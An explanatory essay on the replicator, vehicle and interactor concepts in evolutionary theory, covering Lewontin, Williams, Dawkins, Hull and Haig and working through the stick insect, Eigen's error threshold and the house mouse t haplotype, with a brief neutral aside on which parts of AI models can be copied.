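# Replicators and Vehicles: What Natural Selection Copies and What It Acts On

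## Copying and selection: the basic ideas

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common than others because they survive better or leave more offspring, and their offspring resemble them. In 1859 Charles Darwin described it as acting mainly on organisms. By the 1960s biologists disagreed about whether to focus on organisms, genes or whole groups. One influential response was to distinguish what is copied from generation to generation, in familiar cases a gene, from what has to find food and avoid predators, usually a body. How well the body does this determines how many copies there will be in the next generation. Richard Dawkins, a British zoologist, called the first the replicator and the second the vehicle. David Hull, an American philosopher of biology, kept the replicator but replaced the vehicle with what he called the interactor.

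Both men also applied the idea outside biology. Dawkins suggested that tunes and catchphrases spread by imitation much as genes spread by descent, and Hull used his pair of terms to explain how scientific ideas change. Economists have looked for a counterpart of the gene in the working habits of firms, and some researchers now ask the same question about AI models, which are much easier to copy than animals.

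### Three conditions

The most commonly cited summary of natural selection, or so Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, suspects, comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in body, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
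3. Inheritance: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin's simplest example is a pair of bacterial strains that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and a flask starts with a thousand cells of each. After an hour it holds 8,000 fast cells and 4,000 slow ones. After three hours the counts are 512,000 and 64,000, so the fast strain has gone from half the cells to almost nine-tenths. The strains meet all three conditions because they differ in division rate, that rate affects how many descendants a cell leaves, and daughter cells inherit it. Without inheritance the change would not build up. If every new cell received its rate at random, the newborn cells would be half fast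 and half slow each time, however many daughters the fast mothers had.

Neither strain in this flask takes anything from the other. Lewontin used the case to argue that natural selection does not require competition for scarce resources, even though such competition had led Darwin to the idea. He also specified no mechanism of inheritance. Either genes or cultural transmission from parent to child would do, as long as offspring correlated with their parents.

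The process does not need organisms. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with the raw materials for making more of it and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors sometimes produced molecules that, under some conditions, multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. If both started in equal numbers and kept up those rates for 41 minutes, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to one. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he thought this covered populations and species as well as molecules.

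His 1970 version required a correlation in fitness itself between parents and offspring. In the 1985 version, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he required only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and he called the three conditions necessary and sufficient. Neither version requires offspring to be copies of their parents. It is enough that they tend to take after them, a tendency that biologists measure as heritability. Dawkins came to think that evolution by selection needs something stricter, and much of the later argument about replicators is over whether he was right.

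### Some genetics

A gene, for most purposes, is a stretch of DNA that affects some trait of the organism, often by specifying a protein. Genes lie in a line along the chromosomes, the long DNA molecules in each cell, and a gene's position on a chromosome is its locus. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same locus. In the peppered moth, for example, the alleles at one locus include one for dark wings and one for pale wings. Moths, like most animals, carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, so a moth may have two dark alleles, two pale ones or one of each.

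An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. Its phenotype is everything about it that we can see or measure, from wing colour to behaviour. The two do not match one for one. A moth with one dark and one pale allele looks dark, and food or temperature can make genetically identical animals grow up different.

Mutation is a change in the DNA itself, such as a copying error, that turns one allele into another. It is rare at any given locus. In species that reproduce sexually, recombination is far more common than mutation. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and swap stretches, so each egg or sperm receives a mixture of the alleles that the animal got from its mother and father. A short stretch usually stays whole because a break is unlikely to fall inside it, but long stretches are often broken up.

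### The quarrel over the unit of selection

A "unit of selection" is, roughly, whatever selection favours or weeds out. For Darwin that was mostly the individual organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) illustrates the ordinary view with a herd of deer. Swifter deer escape more predators and leave more offspring, which tend to be swift too, so the herd gets faster over time. The individual deer seems to be the unit of selection here because swiftness is a trait of the whole animal.

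Many biologists also habitually explained traits by their benefit to the group or the species. Lloyd (2000), in *Groups on Groups*, traces the recent quarrel to a 1962 book by Vero Wynne-Edwards, who turned this habit into an explicit theory. He held that animals can sense how large their population has become and adjust their breeding for the good of the population. But in a population of restrained breeders, an animal that breeds at full rate leaves more young than its neighbours. If its young inherit the tendency, restraint becomes rarer, even though every animal would be better off if all of them held back. Selection between groups could in principle outweigh this, but the British biologist John Maynard Smith argued that groups would evolve traits ensuring their own survival only if they were isolated enough for new groups to resemble the groups they came from.

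In 1964, William Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives could spread even if it did not benefit the group, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes as the helper. The same year, Maynard Smith named this process kin selection and distinguished it from the group selection that Wynne-Edwards's theory required.

George C. Williams, an American biologist, argued against group selection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). By his strict standard, an adaptation is a complex trait that solves a particular problem in the environment, and a group can have adaptations of its own only if selection has acted among groups. A trait that just happens to benefit the group does not qualify. Stearns (2011), in *George Christopher Williams*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, credits Williams with changing how biologists think about selection by insisting that it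 acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species.

The evidence for selection above or below the level of the individual was still thin. Lewontin, who was friendlier to the idea than Williams, complained in 1970 that there was a "superabundance" of theory about it and almost no direct tests. But he thought selection could act at several levels at once, even in opposite directions. One of his examples was a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, in which a variant particle in the cell body suppresses the normal version and so multiplies inside the cell, while moulds that carry only the variant die.

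### Williams's evolutionary gene

Williams also argued that a single round of selection only changes the proportions of what is already there. To build an eye or a wing, selection has to add one small change to another over a very long run of generations, so whatever it favours in one generation must still exist in later ones to be favoured again. Phenotypes don't last long enough, because each one ends when the organism dies. Williams used Socrates as an example. The hemlock destroyed his phenotype, and his genotype could not have survived however many children he had, because recombination breaks up an individual's combination of alleles, but his genes may still be around.

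According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Williams defined the gene, for the purposes of evolutionary theory, as any hereditary information on which the selection bias, for or against, is "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change". The selection bias is the rate at which selection makes the information more or less common, and the rate of endogenous change is how fast the information itself turns into something else.

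Suppose an allele has a 1 per cent advantage per generation over its rival, and mutation alters one copy in a million per generation. The advantage is ten thousand times the rate of change, so the allele easily qualifies as an evolutionary gene. A long piece of chromosome might have the same 1 per cent advantage but be broken up by recombination in one generation out of ten. If break-up counts as change, as the Socrates argument requires, the rate of change is ten times the advantage, and the piece does not qualify. It would qualify in a species where recombination rarely broke it up. The evolutionary gene therefore has no fixed length, and whether a stretch of DNA is one depends on the strength of selection as well as on how often mutation or recombination changes it.

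The definition also does not specify what the information is made of, so, according to the encyclopedia's entry, things other than DNA can count as evolutionary genes if they meet the condition. Dawkins's definition of the gene, ten years later, was narrower on this point, covering only portions of "chromosomal material" that might last long enough to serve as a unit of selection. He used his new word, replicator, for the broader category.

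Bodies still matter to selection. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a later chapter of the 1966 book, Williams wrote that selection favours a gene only for its average effectiveness in producing individuals that are good at passing it on. A gene for dark wings spreads because dark moths do well. Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, used this point against Dawkins in 1977, arguing that genes could not be the units of selection because selection acts on whole organisms, and genes do not each build a separate part of an organism. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) describes the two camps as stressing different parts of an account of selection that both accepted. Dawkins had a demanding idea of what it takes to pass structure down the generations, while Gould cared about what is directly involved in living and dying. That seems right, and it suggests that the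 two camps were using "unit of selection" in different senses.

### Replicator, vehicle, interactor

Dawkins introduced the replicator in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and later defined it as anything of which copies are made. His concept of a vehicle, set out most fully in 1982, is a discrete unit, such as an organism, that houses replicators and works to preserve and spread them. Hull proposed the term interactor in 1980 for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others.

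Hull also narrowed the definition of a replicator to an entity that passes on its structure largely intact when it replicates. He complained that people in the older debate had used one phrase for two roles. Anyone who asks what the unit of selection is should therefore say whether they mean what is copied or what interacts with the environment. In the peppered moth, the wing-colour allele is copied and the moth interacts with the environment. Hull describes selection as a process in which the success and failure of interactors cause some replicators to become more common than others. Lloyd judges that separating the two questions removes one apparent disagreement, between those who said that selection acts on genes and those who said that it acts on organisms. She adds that both camps took up Hull's paper, which had not happened with Lewontin's or Dawkins's.

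Replicator and vehicle are roles, so one thing can fill both. In Spiegelman's test tubes, an enzyme copied RNA molecules that had no separate body, and each molecule's own structure affected how fast the enzyme copied it.

Godfrey-Smith finds two elements in the way Dawkins and Hull use the idea of a copy. The new thing resembles the old one, and a suitable chain of causes runs from the old one to the new. Read loosely, these conditions count too many things as copies. Human thumbs, for example, resemble the thumbs of the previous generation and are causally connected to them. Hull's 1980 wording, on which a replicator passes on its structure *directly*, probably excludes thumbs, since no thumb serves as the pattern for another. Dawkins distinguished good replicators from poor ones by how long they last in the form of copies, how often they are copied and how accurately.

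A replicator does not have to copy itself, either. In 1991 Lewontin objected to calling genes self-replicating, arguing that a cell's proteins do the copying and use the gene only as a model. He is right about the chemistry, and the encyclopedia's entry on replication agrees, comparing the process to photocopying, in which the machine does all the work but people care only about the page. His objection does not affect the two definitions above, because neither specifies what does the copying.

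Some writers also ask who or what benefits from selection. In *Replicators and Vehicles*, Dawkins says that birds' wings are for flying and spiders' webs are for catching insects, but DNA is not "for" anything. On his view, adaptations exist for the good of the replicators. Lloyd treats the question of who benefits as separate from both copying and interaction. Godfrey-Smith thinks talk of an ultimate beneficiary is mostly metaphor, because once we know which things a trait helped to survive and multiply, there is no further fact to find.

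### The copyable parts of an AI system

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots has several parts that people or programs can copy separately. Its weights are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to input. The code is the program that runs the weights, which are useless without it. The training data is the text and other material from which an automatic process set the weights, and it is not normally shipped with the finished model. A prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it, which may include standing instructions as well as a question. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task. Weights, code, data and prompts are all files or text, so a computer can duplicate them exactly. Two instances that start from the same weights and prompt, however, can diverge within a sentence, because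 such systems commonly choose each next piece of text partly at random.

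## The stick insect: why Dawkins counts genes and not organisms as replicators

Many stick insects reproduce without males. The female lays unfertilised eggs, which hatch into daughters that grow up to look almost exactly like her. They seem to be copies of her, so by Dawkins's definition she ought to be a replicator.

In 1982 Dawkins argued that an asexual stick insect is not a replicator. If she loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with six. If a mutation changes the DNA in one of her eggs, the daughter from that egg carries the change and passes it on to her own daughters. Because changes to the genome in her eggs are inherited and damage to her body is not, Dawkins counted the genome as a replicator and the insect as its vehicle. In *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, he later said more bluntly that the vehicle doesn't get itself copied.

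Dawkins ruled out sexual organisms as replicators, as Williams had, because recombination breaks up each animal's combination of alleles. That does not happen in an asexual line, so he needed a separate argument there. In 1930 the British geneticist R. A. Fisher had treated the whole genome of an asexual organism as a single gene, and Dawkins was happy to call such a genome one replicator. "But the organism itself is not a replicator," he added, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

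Hull disagreed and accepted that asexual organisms can be replicators, because an asexual mother passes on her structure largely intact, which was all he required. Dawkins also required that if the original had been different in some respect, the copy would have been different in the same respect.

### Which changes carry over

Dawkins's test seems the better guide to what selection can build on, since differences that offspring do not inherit never accumulate over generations. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981), a reply to the philosopher Mary Midgley's attack on *The Selfish Gene*, gives the example of fast runners that escape predators more often but do not owe their speed to their genes. Similarly, a five-legged stick insect may well die sooner than her sisters, but her death does not make the species better at keeping its legs.

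Haig (2012), in *The Strategic Gene*, makes the point with a subtler case. Suppose heavier babies survive more often, and birth weight runs in families. Suppose also that mothers of every genotype have heavier and healthier babies in good conditions, and that this is the only reason heavier babies survive more often. Then average birth weight will not change over the generations. Selection requires the causes of differences in survival to be heritable, not just a trait that correlates with survival.

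Dawkins's assumption that changes to the body stay out of the eggs is an old one. In the 1890s the German biologist August Weismann gave the name "germ plasm" to the hereditary material that runs from one generation's reproductive cells to the next. In 1958 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, added the chemical rule that a cell can use the sequence of its DNA to build a protein but can't use the sequence of a protein to write DNA. The assumption also limits what "genome" can mean in the stick insect argument. The insect doesn't pass on a mutation in one of her leg cells, so only the DNA in her eggs, or in the cells that give rise to them, meets Dawkins's test.

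The philosopher Robert Brandon thought the test too strict. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his objection that it is easy to imagine self-repairing replicators whose structural changes would not necessarily reach their copies. Brandon thought copying should instead be judged by how direct and accurate it is. Both are matters of degree, so an organism could count as a replicator under certain circumstances.

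The objection is a good one because DNA itself fits the description. Cells find and correct many errors in DNA, and a corrected error leaves no more trace in the next generation than a lost leg does. So the test must be whether some changes carry over and last, not whether every change does. Some changes in an egg's DNA escape repair and persist for thousands of generations, while almost nothing that happens to the insect's body does.

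### Marks on the DNA

The "almost" is necessary because some changes reach the next generation without altering the DNA sequence. The best-known examples are epigenetic marks, chemical additions to DNA or to the proteins that package it. These marks affect how active a gene is.

Lu and Bourrat (2017) collect several cases in *The Evolutionary Gene and the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*. Mice with the same genotype can have different fur colours because they carry different amounts of one such mark, methylation, near a gene called agouti, and their offspring can inherit the pattern. In another mouse experiment, a mutant version of a gene called KIT gave its carriers a white tail tip. Most of their offspring had the white tip too, even when they inherited two normal copies of the gene. The researchers traced the effect, which lasted about five generations, to RNA that the father's mutant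 gene produced and his sperm delivered. The single-celled *Paramecium* is covered in tiny hairs, and a new cell uses its parent's arrangement of hairs as a template for its own.

Haig replies that if a mark, once attached, is faithfully inherited and more or less permanent, the marked and unmarked sequences count as alternative genes. If a line of descent keeps switching between the two states, he thinks the switching is better seen as one of the gene's effects. Lu and Bourrat go further and argue that evolutionary theory never needed genes to be made of DNA. On their account, anything heritable that makes a difference to the phenotype can be an evolutionary gene, including the pattern of hairs on a *Paramecium*. They accept that marks are usually less stable than DNA, but cite a study of thale cress in which the marks changed slowly enough for selection to act on them.

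None of this makes the stick insect a replicator. A stable mark passes Dawkins's test because altering it alters the offspring, so it counts as a replicator along with the genome. The pattern of hairs is a harder case for him because it is a feature of the body. But even there, only the pattern replicates, not the whole animal, and a stick insect's leg does not serve as a template for her daughters' legs.

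### Longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity

Between his first two books, Dawkins changed what he meant by longevity, one of his three marks of a good replicator. In 1976 it included the stability of the individual molecule. By 1982 it meant only how long a gene lasts in the form of copies.

The change made sense, because no DNA molecule in a dividing line of cells stays whole for long. To copy a double helix, enzymes separate the two strands and build a new partner for each, so both helices are half new. After ten rounds there are 1,024 helices, and only two of them contain a strand of the original. The order of the letters lasts, though. Midgley had objected that a gene can't perpetuate itself, only likenesses of itself. Dawkins thought this was obvious and no threat to his argument, since genes survive "in the form of information copies of themselves". The molecule's durability still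 matters, but only because a molecule that falls apart too soon leaves no copies.

Fecundity is how often copying happens. In Spiegelman's test tubes it could be measured by the doubling time. In an animal it is harder to say which copies to count, because nearly all the copies of a stick insect's genes are in body cells that will die with her. A genome may also contain several hundred copies of one gene in a row, but these sit at different loci, so they do not compete with each other as alleles do. Selection depends on how many copies an allele has in the next generation compared with the other alleles at the same locus.

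Copying fidelity is accuracy. If half the copies of a useful allele contained errors, it would need a twofold advantage just to maintain its numbers. Freitas and Merkle quote Brandon's summary that a replicator lasts longer if it produces more copies and more accurate ones. Longevity, in the sense of the survival of information, is therefore largely a result of fecundity and copying fidelity.

Accuracy also depends on more than the gene, which gives some force to Lewontin's complaint that DNA does not copy itself. An error-prone enzyme will make many more errors than an accurate one when copying the same stretch of DNA. A gene therefore has a particular copying fidelity only in a given kind of cell.

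### Active, passive, germ-line and dead-end replicators

Dawkins also distinguished active from passive replicators. An active replicator influences its own chance of being copied. A gene that helps to build a working protein is active, because the protein affects how the animal fares. A passive replicator has no such influence, and the usual example is a stretch of DNA that the cell never transcribes into RNA. But untranscribed DNA is not always passive, because it can affect the body in other ways. Haig describes a stretch of DNA next to the human gamma-globin genes, which help to make hemoglobin before birth. In acid conditions this DNA folds back on itself and hinders the genes' transcription. Mutations that disturb the fold are associated with an inherited condition in which fetal hemoglobin persists.

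The other division is between germ-line replicators, which could be the ancestors of an endless line of copies, and dead-end replicators, which could not. A gene in an egg or sperm is a germ-line replicator, but the same gene in a skin or leg cell is a dead end because body cells divide a limited number of times and then die. A gene in a sperm that never reaches an egg is still a germ-line replicator because it had the potential to start such a line.

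Adaptations can accumulate over many generations only in replicators that are both active and germ-line. A replicator that has no effect on its chances of being copied may become common by luck but not by selection. Selection can favour a dead-end replicator for a while, as when a cancer cell outgrows its neighbours, but its copies die with the body.

But the dead-end copies produce most of the advantage. The genes in a stick insect's leg muscles help her walk to food, which benefits the copies in her eggs. If we classify the physical copies one at a time, we put the copies that produce the advantage in a different class from those that benefit. Haig's account of the gene tries to deal with this problem.

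### How long a stretch survives recombination

Midgley also raised the question of how large a gene can be. *The Selfish Gene* had given the example of honeybees, in which two genes seemed to control "hygienic" behaviour. Midgley objected that it might take about seventy generations of outbreeding to show that each was a single gene and not a row of neighbouring genes that are usually inherited together. Dawkins answered that, for his purposes, such a row is one gene if it holds together for long enough.

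If *r* is the chance that recombination breaks a particular stretch of DNA in one generation, the chance that the stretch stays whole for *t* generations along one line of descent is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table compares two stretches, one a hundred times more likely to break than the other.

| Generations | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
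| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |

In humans, a value of 0.01 corresponds on average to about a million letters of DNA, and 0.0001 to about ten thousand. The shorter stretch is therefore about as likely to stay intact for ten thousand generations as the longer one is for a hundred.

No length in the table is a cutoff for replicators, which is why Dawkins called his gene an "asymptotic" concept. Like Williams, he counted a stretch as one unit if its risk of being split is small compared with the selection on it. If selection removes 1 per cent of a variant's copies each generation, only the shorter stretch qualifies. At 20 per cent both do, so stronger selection allows larger replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite rule, which is hard to reconcile with Dawkins's test.

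The formula also slightly underestimates how long a stretch's information lasts, because a swap between two chromosomes that carry the same alleles changes nothing. In a population with little genetic variation, long stretches can keep their information through many breaks. Hull extended his own category of replicators on this basis, allowing that even sexual organisms could qualify in species with low variability.

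Haig measures the same thing across a population instead of along a line of descent. Suppose 30 per cent of chromosomes carry variant X at one site and 30 per cent carry variant Y at another. If the two were unrelated, about 9 per cent would carry both. If 30 per cent carry both, X and Y always occur together, and selection has the same result whether X, Y or the pair causes the advantage. Geneticists call such an association linkage disequilibrium. It often weakens gradually with distance, so the evolutionary gene around one site may overlap the gene around the next.

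Godfrey-Smith objected in 2009 that an evolving population should consist of definite, countable things, and that genes with such vague edges are not. Haig replied that Godfrey-Smith had confused two counts. The number of different genes in a bacterium does depend on where we draw the boundaries. But a million bacteria carry a million copies of any given site, wherever the boundaries go, and selection acts by changing the numbers of the variants at that site. This seems a sufficient answer for measuring selection, although it means giving up the idea that genes lie along the chromosome like beads.

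Species are an extreme case. Grey squirrels, introduced to Britain, have displaced red squirrels from most of its forests. Red and grey DNA never mix, so every part of the red genome has declined together. Haig says one could treat each species' whole gene pool as a single evolutionary gene here, or reserve the concept for populations that interbreed.

### How long a sequence survives copying errors

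The stick insect's line does not recombine with any other, so *r* is zero and the formula puts no limit on the size of a replicator. Copying errors must set the limit. Manfred Eigen, a German chemist, worked out this limit in 1971 while studying how the first genetic molecules could have evolved.

Take a population of sequences, each *L* letters long, with a chance *u* of an error at each letter. One sequence, the best, leaves *s* copies for every copy that any of its mutants leaves. A copy of the best sequence is free of errors with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. If we ignore the rare mutants that change back, as the derivation in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* does, the best sequence holds its place only while *s* times that probability is greater than 1. Rearranging gives the maximum length:

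*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

With an error rate of 1 per cent, a sequence with a twofold advantage can be about 69 letters long, and one with a tenfold advantage about 230. Beyond that limit, the best sequence is lost among its own mutants. According to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, 1 per cent was an optimistic figure for early life, and it allows about 100 letters, enough to encode a chain of 33 amino acids. A bigger advantage doesn't help much because the limit grows only with its logarithm. Raising the advantage, *s*, from 2 to 1,000 makes the limit only about ten times longer, the same gain as a tenfold cut in the error rate.

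More accurate copying requires proteins, encoding proteins requires longer sequences, and longer sequences require more accurate copying. *Hypercycle* describes this circle, known as Eigen's paradox, and adds that the genomes of living organisms are roughly as long as the inverse of their error rate per letter, which means about one error each time a genome is copied. The HIV simulations in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* also fit the formula, with the error rate at which the population's structure collapsed falling almost in inverse proportion to genome length.

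The result depends on a crude assumption, though. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that most work on the threshold assumes one best sequence and gives all the others the same lower replication rate, so no mutation is lethal. Under other assumptions, the threshold may move or vanish. But the threshold doesn't depend on chance effects in small populations, since under Eigen's assumptions it appears even in an infinite one.

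Suppose a stick insect's genome has a billion letters and three in every billion change per generation, which is plausible for an insect. The average egg then has three new mutations, and only about one egg in twenty has none. According to the formula, her genome would need a twentyfold advantage over its mutants to survive as an exact sequence. It has no such advantage, yet stick insects persist, presumably because most mutations make little or no difference. If only one mutation in a hundred did harm, the relevant error rate would be a hundred times lower, and the formula would allow a genome a hundred times longer.

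### When is a copy the same?

A daughter's genome is usually not a letter-by-letter copy of her mother's, but it nearly always builds the same kind of insect, so it is a copy by that looser standard. A defender of the organism can object that Dawkins unfairly ignores a few mutations in the genome but counts a missing leg as a difference in the body. By the looser standard, the daughter is a copy of her mother too.

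The choice of description would be a serious problem if replication were only resemblance, but Dawkins's test also concerns whether differences are passed on, and there the choice matters less. A mutation turns up again in the insect's granddaughters even if it has no effect on her, while the missing leg does not, however finely or coarsely we describe the insects.

Haig decides what counts as the same gene mostly by descent, where looser accounts use resemblance. He distinguishes a gene as a type, meaning a kind of sequence, from its tokens, the physical molecules. Each type begins with one token that arose by mutation, and all later tokens belong to the branching tree of copies descended from it. A further mutation starts a new tree. Haig identifies genes by sequence, so two different sequences are different genes even if their effects are identical. Lu and Bourrat instead group inherited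 marks that lead to the same difference in phenotype "at a given grain of description". Both approaches are workable, but they give different counts of the variants in a population, and the definition of a replicator doesn't settle which to use. Haig is pragmatic, pointing out that people manage to talk about the Rocky Mountains even though no line on the ground shows where they begin.

David Haig's "strategic gene" is the set of gene tokens (individual physical copies) that cause some effect, together with the tokens of the same type that are more likely to be copied because of it. In a drifting single-celled alga whose daughter cells separate at once, the set is a single token. In most animals it includes tokens in body cells, which produce the effects, and tokens in eggs or sperm, which benefit. Haig does not count the whole tree of copies as one selfish gene, because once every member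 of a species carries an allele, a gene that promoted all its copies would make every animal kind to every other, which does not happen.

It can also extend over several animals. Mouse pups huddle for warmth, and each burns its own fat to heat the whole litter. The pups' alleles from their mother come from the two she had at each locus. If she mated with several males, the alleles from the fathers are more varied, so a father's allele in one pup is less likely to have copies in the others and gains less from warming them. Haig therefore predicts that genes inherited from fathers will favour less heating. He cites his own earlier papers for evidence that such genes do reduce heat production in the pups' fat.

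The biologists Andy Gardner and John Welch prefer to identify the selfish gene with a single token, meaning one physical copy. They argued in 2011 that a set of related copies is a statistical object, and that it is hard to see how it could cause anything. Haig answers that their approach attributes everything a gene does to one token and so loses the division of labour between tokens. The stick insect shows why he wants to keep that division. For any stretch of her genome, the set includes the copies in her legs as well as those in her eggs. When she loses a leg, the copies in it stop helping her find food, but the copies in her eggs are unchanged.

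## A mouse gene that spreads while harming its carriers: vehicle or interactor

When a stick insect finds food, every gene in her eggs benefits. Some genes, however, can spread without helping the animal that carries them, and a few spread while harming it. Geneticists have studied one of these harmful genes, in the house mouse, since 1927.

Mice have two copies of chromosome 17 and normally pass each to about half of their offspring. In some wild mice, one copy carries a variant called the *t* haplotype (a haplotype is a set of alleles on one chromosome that tend to be inherited together). A female with one *t* passes it to half of her young, but a male can pass it to as many as 99 per cent of his. Many versions of *t* kill any embryo that inherits the same version from both parents. With other versions, these embryos survive, but the males are sterile. Geneticists write + for the ordinary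 chromosome, so a carrier, which has one of each, is +/*t*.

### Poison and antidote

A carrier male makes *t* sperm and + sperm in equal numbers, but the *t* sperm fertilise most of the eggs. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* attributes this bias to a poison and an antidote. Genes on *t* produce substances that interfere with the tails of developing sperm. The substances can reach all of these cells through narrow bridges between them, but another gene on *t* protects the cells that contain it, so the + sperm swim badly.

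This works only if the poison genes and the protective gene stay together, because a chromosome with the poison and no protection would disable its own sperm. The *t* haplotype covers 30 to 40 million letters of DNA, about a third of chromosome 17, and recombination would break up an ordinary stretch of that length in nearly one in five generations. But *t* includes four inversions, sections that are reversed relative to the + chromosome, and these stop the two from swapping pieces. A carrier therefore passes on all of *t* or none of it, so *t* is one very large replicator. It is also an active replicator, because it raises its own chance of being copied.

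Laboratory crosses show the bias clearly. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, carrier males mated with +/+ females, and 89.7 per cent of the 175 pups inherited *t*. When the mother was the carrier, 51.8 per cent of 203 pups inherited it, which is not statistically different from half. No pup in any cross had two copies of *t*.

In crosses between two carriers, about 91 per cent of the surviving pups should have carried *t* if males had transmitted it as strongly as before, but only 78.6 per cent of 109 did. That would fit a male transmission rate of about 73 per cent, which suggests that a male's bias depends partly on the female he mates with.

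### How far *t* should spread

Let *H* be the proportion of adults that are carriers, and *m* the proportion of a carrier male's sperm that carry *t*, counting only those that fertilise an egg. If embryos with two copies always die, every other adult is +/+. Half the eggs of carrier females contain *t*, so its frequency among all eggs is *H*/2. Its frequency among successful sperm is *mH*. If mating is random, the next generation starts out with:

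- *t*/*t* embryos, which die, in proportion *mH*²/2
- +/*t* embryos in proportion *H*(1/2 + *m* − *mH*)
- +/+ embryos, which make up the rest

The proportion of carriers among the survivors is therefore *H*(1/2 + *m* − *mH*) / (1 − *mH*²/2). While *t* is rare, this is roughly *H*(1/2 + *m*), so with *m* at 0.95 the proportion grows by about 45 per cent a generation. It rises from one mouse in a thousand to one in ten in about thirteen generations.

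As carriers become common, they mate with each other more often and lose more embryos. The spread stops when *H* is the same in two successive generations, which happens when 1/2 + *m* − *mH* = 1 − *mH*²/2. The solution is *H* = 1 − √((1 − *m*)/*m*). Each carrier has one *t* among its two copies of the chromosome, so the frequency of *t*, called *q*, is half of that:

*q* = 1/2 − (1/2)·√((1 − *m*)/*m*)

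| Male transmission, *m* | Carriers among adults | Frequency of *t*, *q* | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.250 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 0.333 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.385 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.450 | 40% |

At *m* = 0.95, the population would lose more than a quarter of its embryos each generation, and *t* still would not decline. Ordinary selection on mice limits *t*, because each embryo that dies removes two copies, but *t* settles at a level that is very bad for the mice.

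Most known transmission distorters harm their carriers, but this may be partly because harmless ones are hard to detect. A harmless distorter would quickly replace the alternative chromosome, leaving no difference to detect.

### Why wild mice have less of it

The formula predicts far more *t* than biologists find. Dunn (1957), in *Studies of the genetic variability in populations of wild house mice*, estimated that carriers might make up as much as 50 per cent of most wild populations, which corresponds to a *q* of only 0.25. More recent papers suggest that *t* is even less common. *Insights into mammalian biology from the wild house mouse Mus musculus* reports that *t* occurs at low frequency in natural populations, and *Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse, Mus musculus and its close relative Mus spretus* describes carriers as rare.

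One reason for the gap may be that the formula assumes a huge population that mates at random. Hartl (1970), in *Analysis of a general population genetic model of meiotic drive*, solved a model of this kind in detail. "Meiotic drive" is the usual name for a chromosome getting into more than its share of the offspring. Hartl warned that the model was only a very rough approximation for mice, which tend to breed in small, inbred family units.

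Lewontin and Dunn (1960) had already simulated small populations in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of a Polymorphism in the House Mouse*. Their explanation was that chance removes *t* from small breeding groups, and that some groups die out because of *t*. Suppose a +/+ male and a carrier female start a group, and one son and one daughter become the next breeding pair. There is a one in four chance that neither inherited *t*, in which case the group lacks it until a migrant brings it back. When *t*/*t* embryos die, the + chromosome can't disappear in the same way, because every surviving mouse has at least one.

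Groups are more likely to die out with the versions of *t* that sterilise males. If two carriers found a group and *m* is 0.95, each son has a 47.5 per cent chance of being *t*/*t* and sterile. If the group raises two sons, there is a 23 per cent chance that both are sterile. Unless a fertile male then arrives from outside, the group dies out, along with its copies of *t*.

Later simulations gave the idea less support, at least for the lethal versions. *The Effect of Migration on the Maintenance of a Lethal Polymorphism in the House Mouse* varied group size and the migration rate between groups, with transmission at 0.95, and found that chance would have an important effect only under restricted conditions. *Impact of migration and fitness on the stability of lethal t-haplotype polymorphism* found that some combinations of group size and migration gave realistic frequencies, but the range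 was too narrow to be a likely explanation. Small groups may well contribute to the gap, but they probably don't account for all of it.

The predicted *q* also falls, from 0.33 to 0.29, if the male's transmission rate is 0.90 with +/+ females but only 0.73 with carriers, as the laboratory crosses suggest. Lower survival among carriers would reduce it more. With *m* at 0.90, *q* would be 0.17 if carriers were 20 per cent less likely than +/+ mice to survive to breed, and 0.09 if they were 25 per cent less likely. At about 29 per cent, *t* would vanish.

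Polyandry, in which a female mates with more than one male, is another possibility. Suppose every female mates with two males, and half of a carrier male's sperm are useless. When competing with a +/+ male, he would father about a third of the litter instead of half. With *m* at 0.95, a rare *t* would then spread by about 13 per cent a generation instead of 45, and a modest reduction in carriers' fitness could stop it. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* considers this explanation for a population in which *t* declined.

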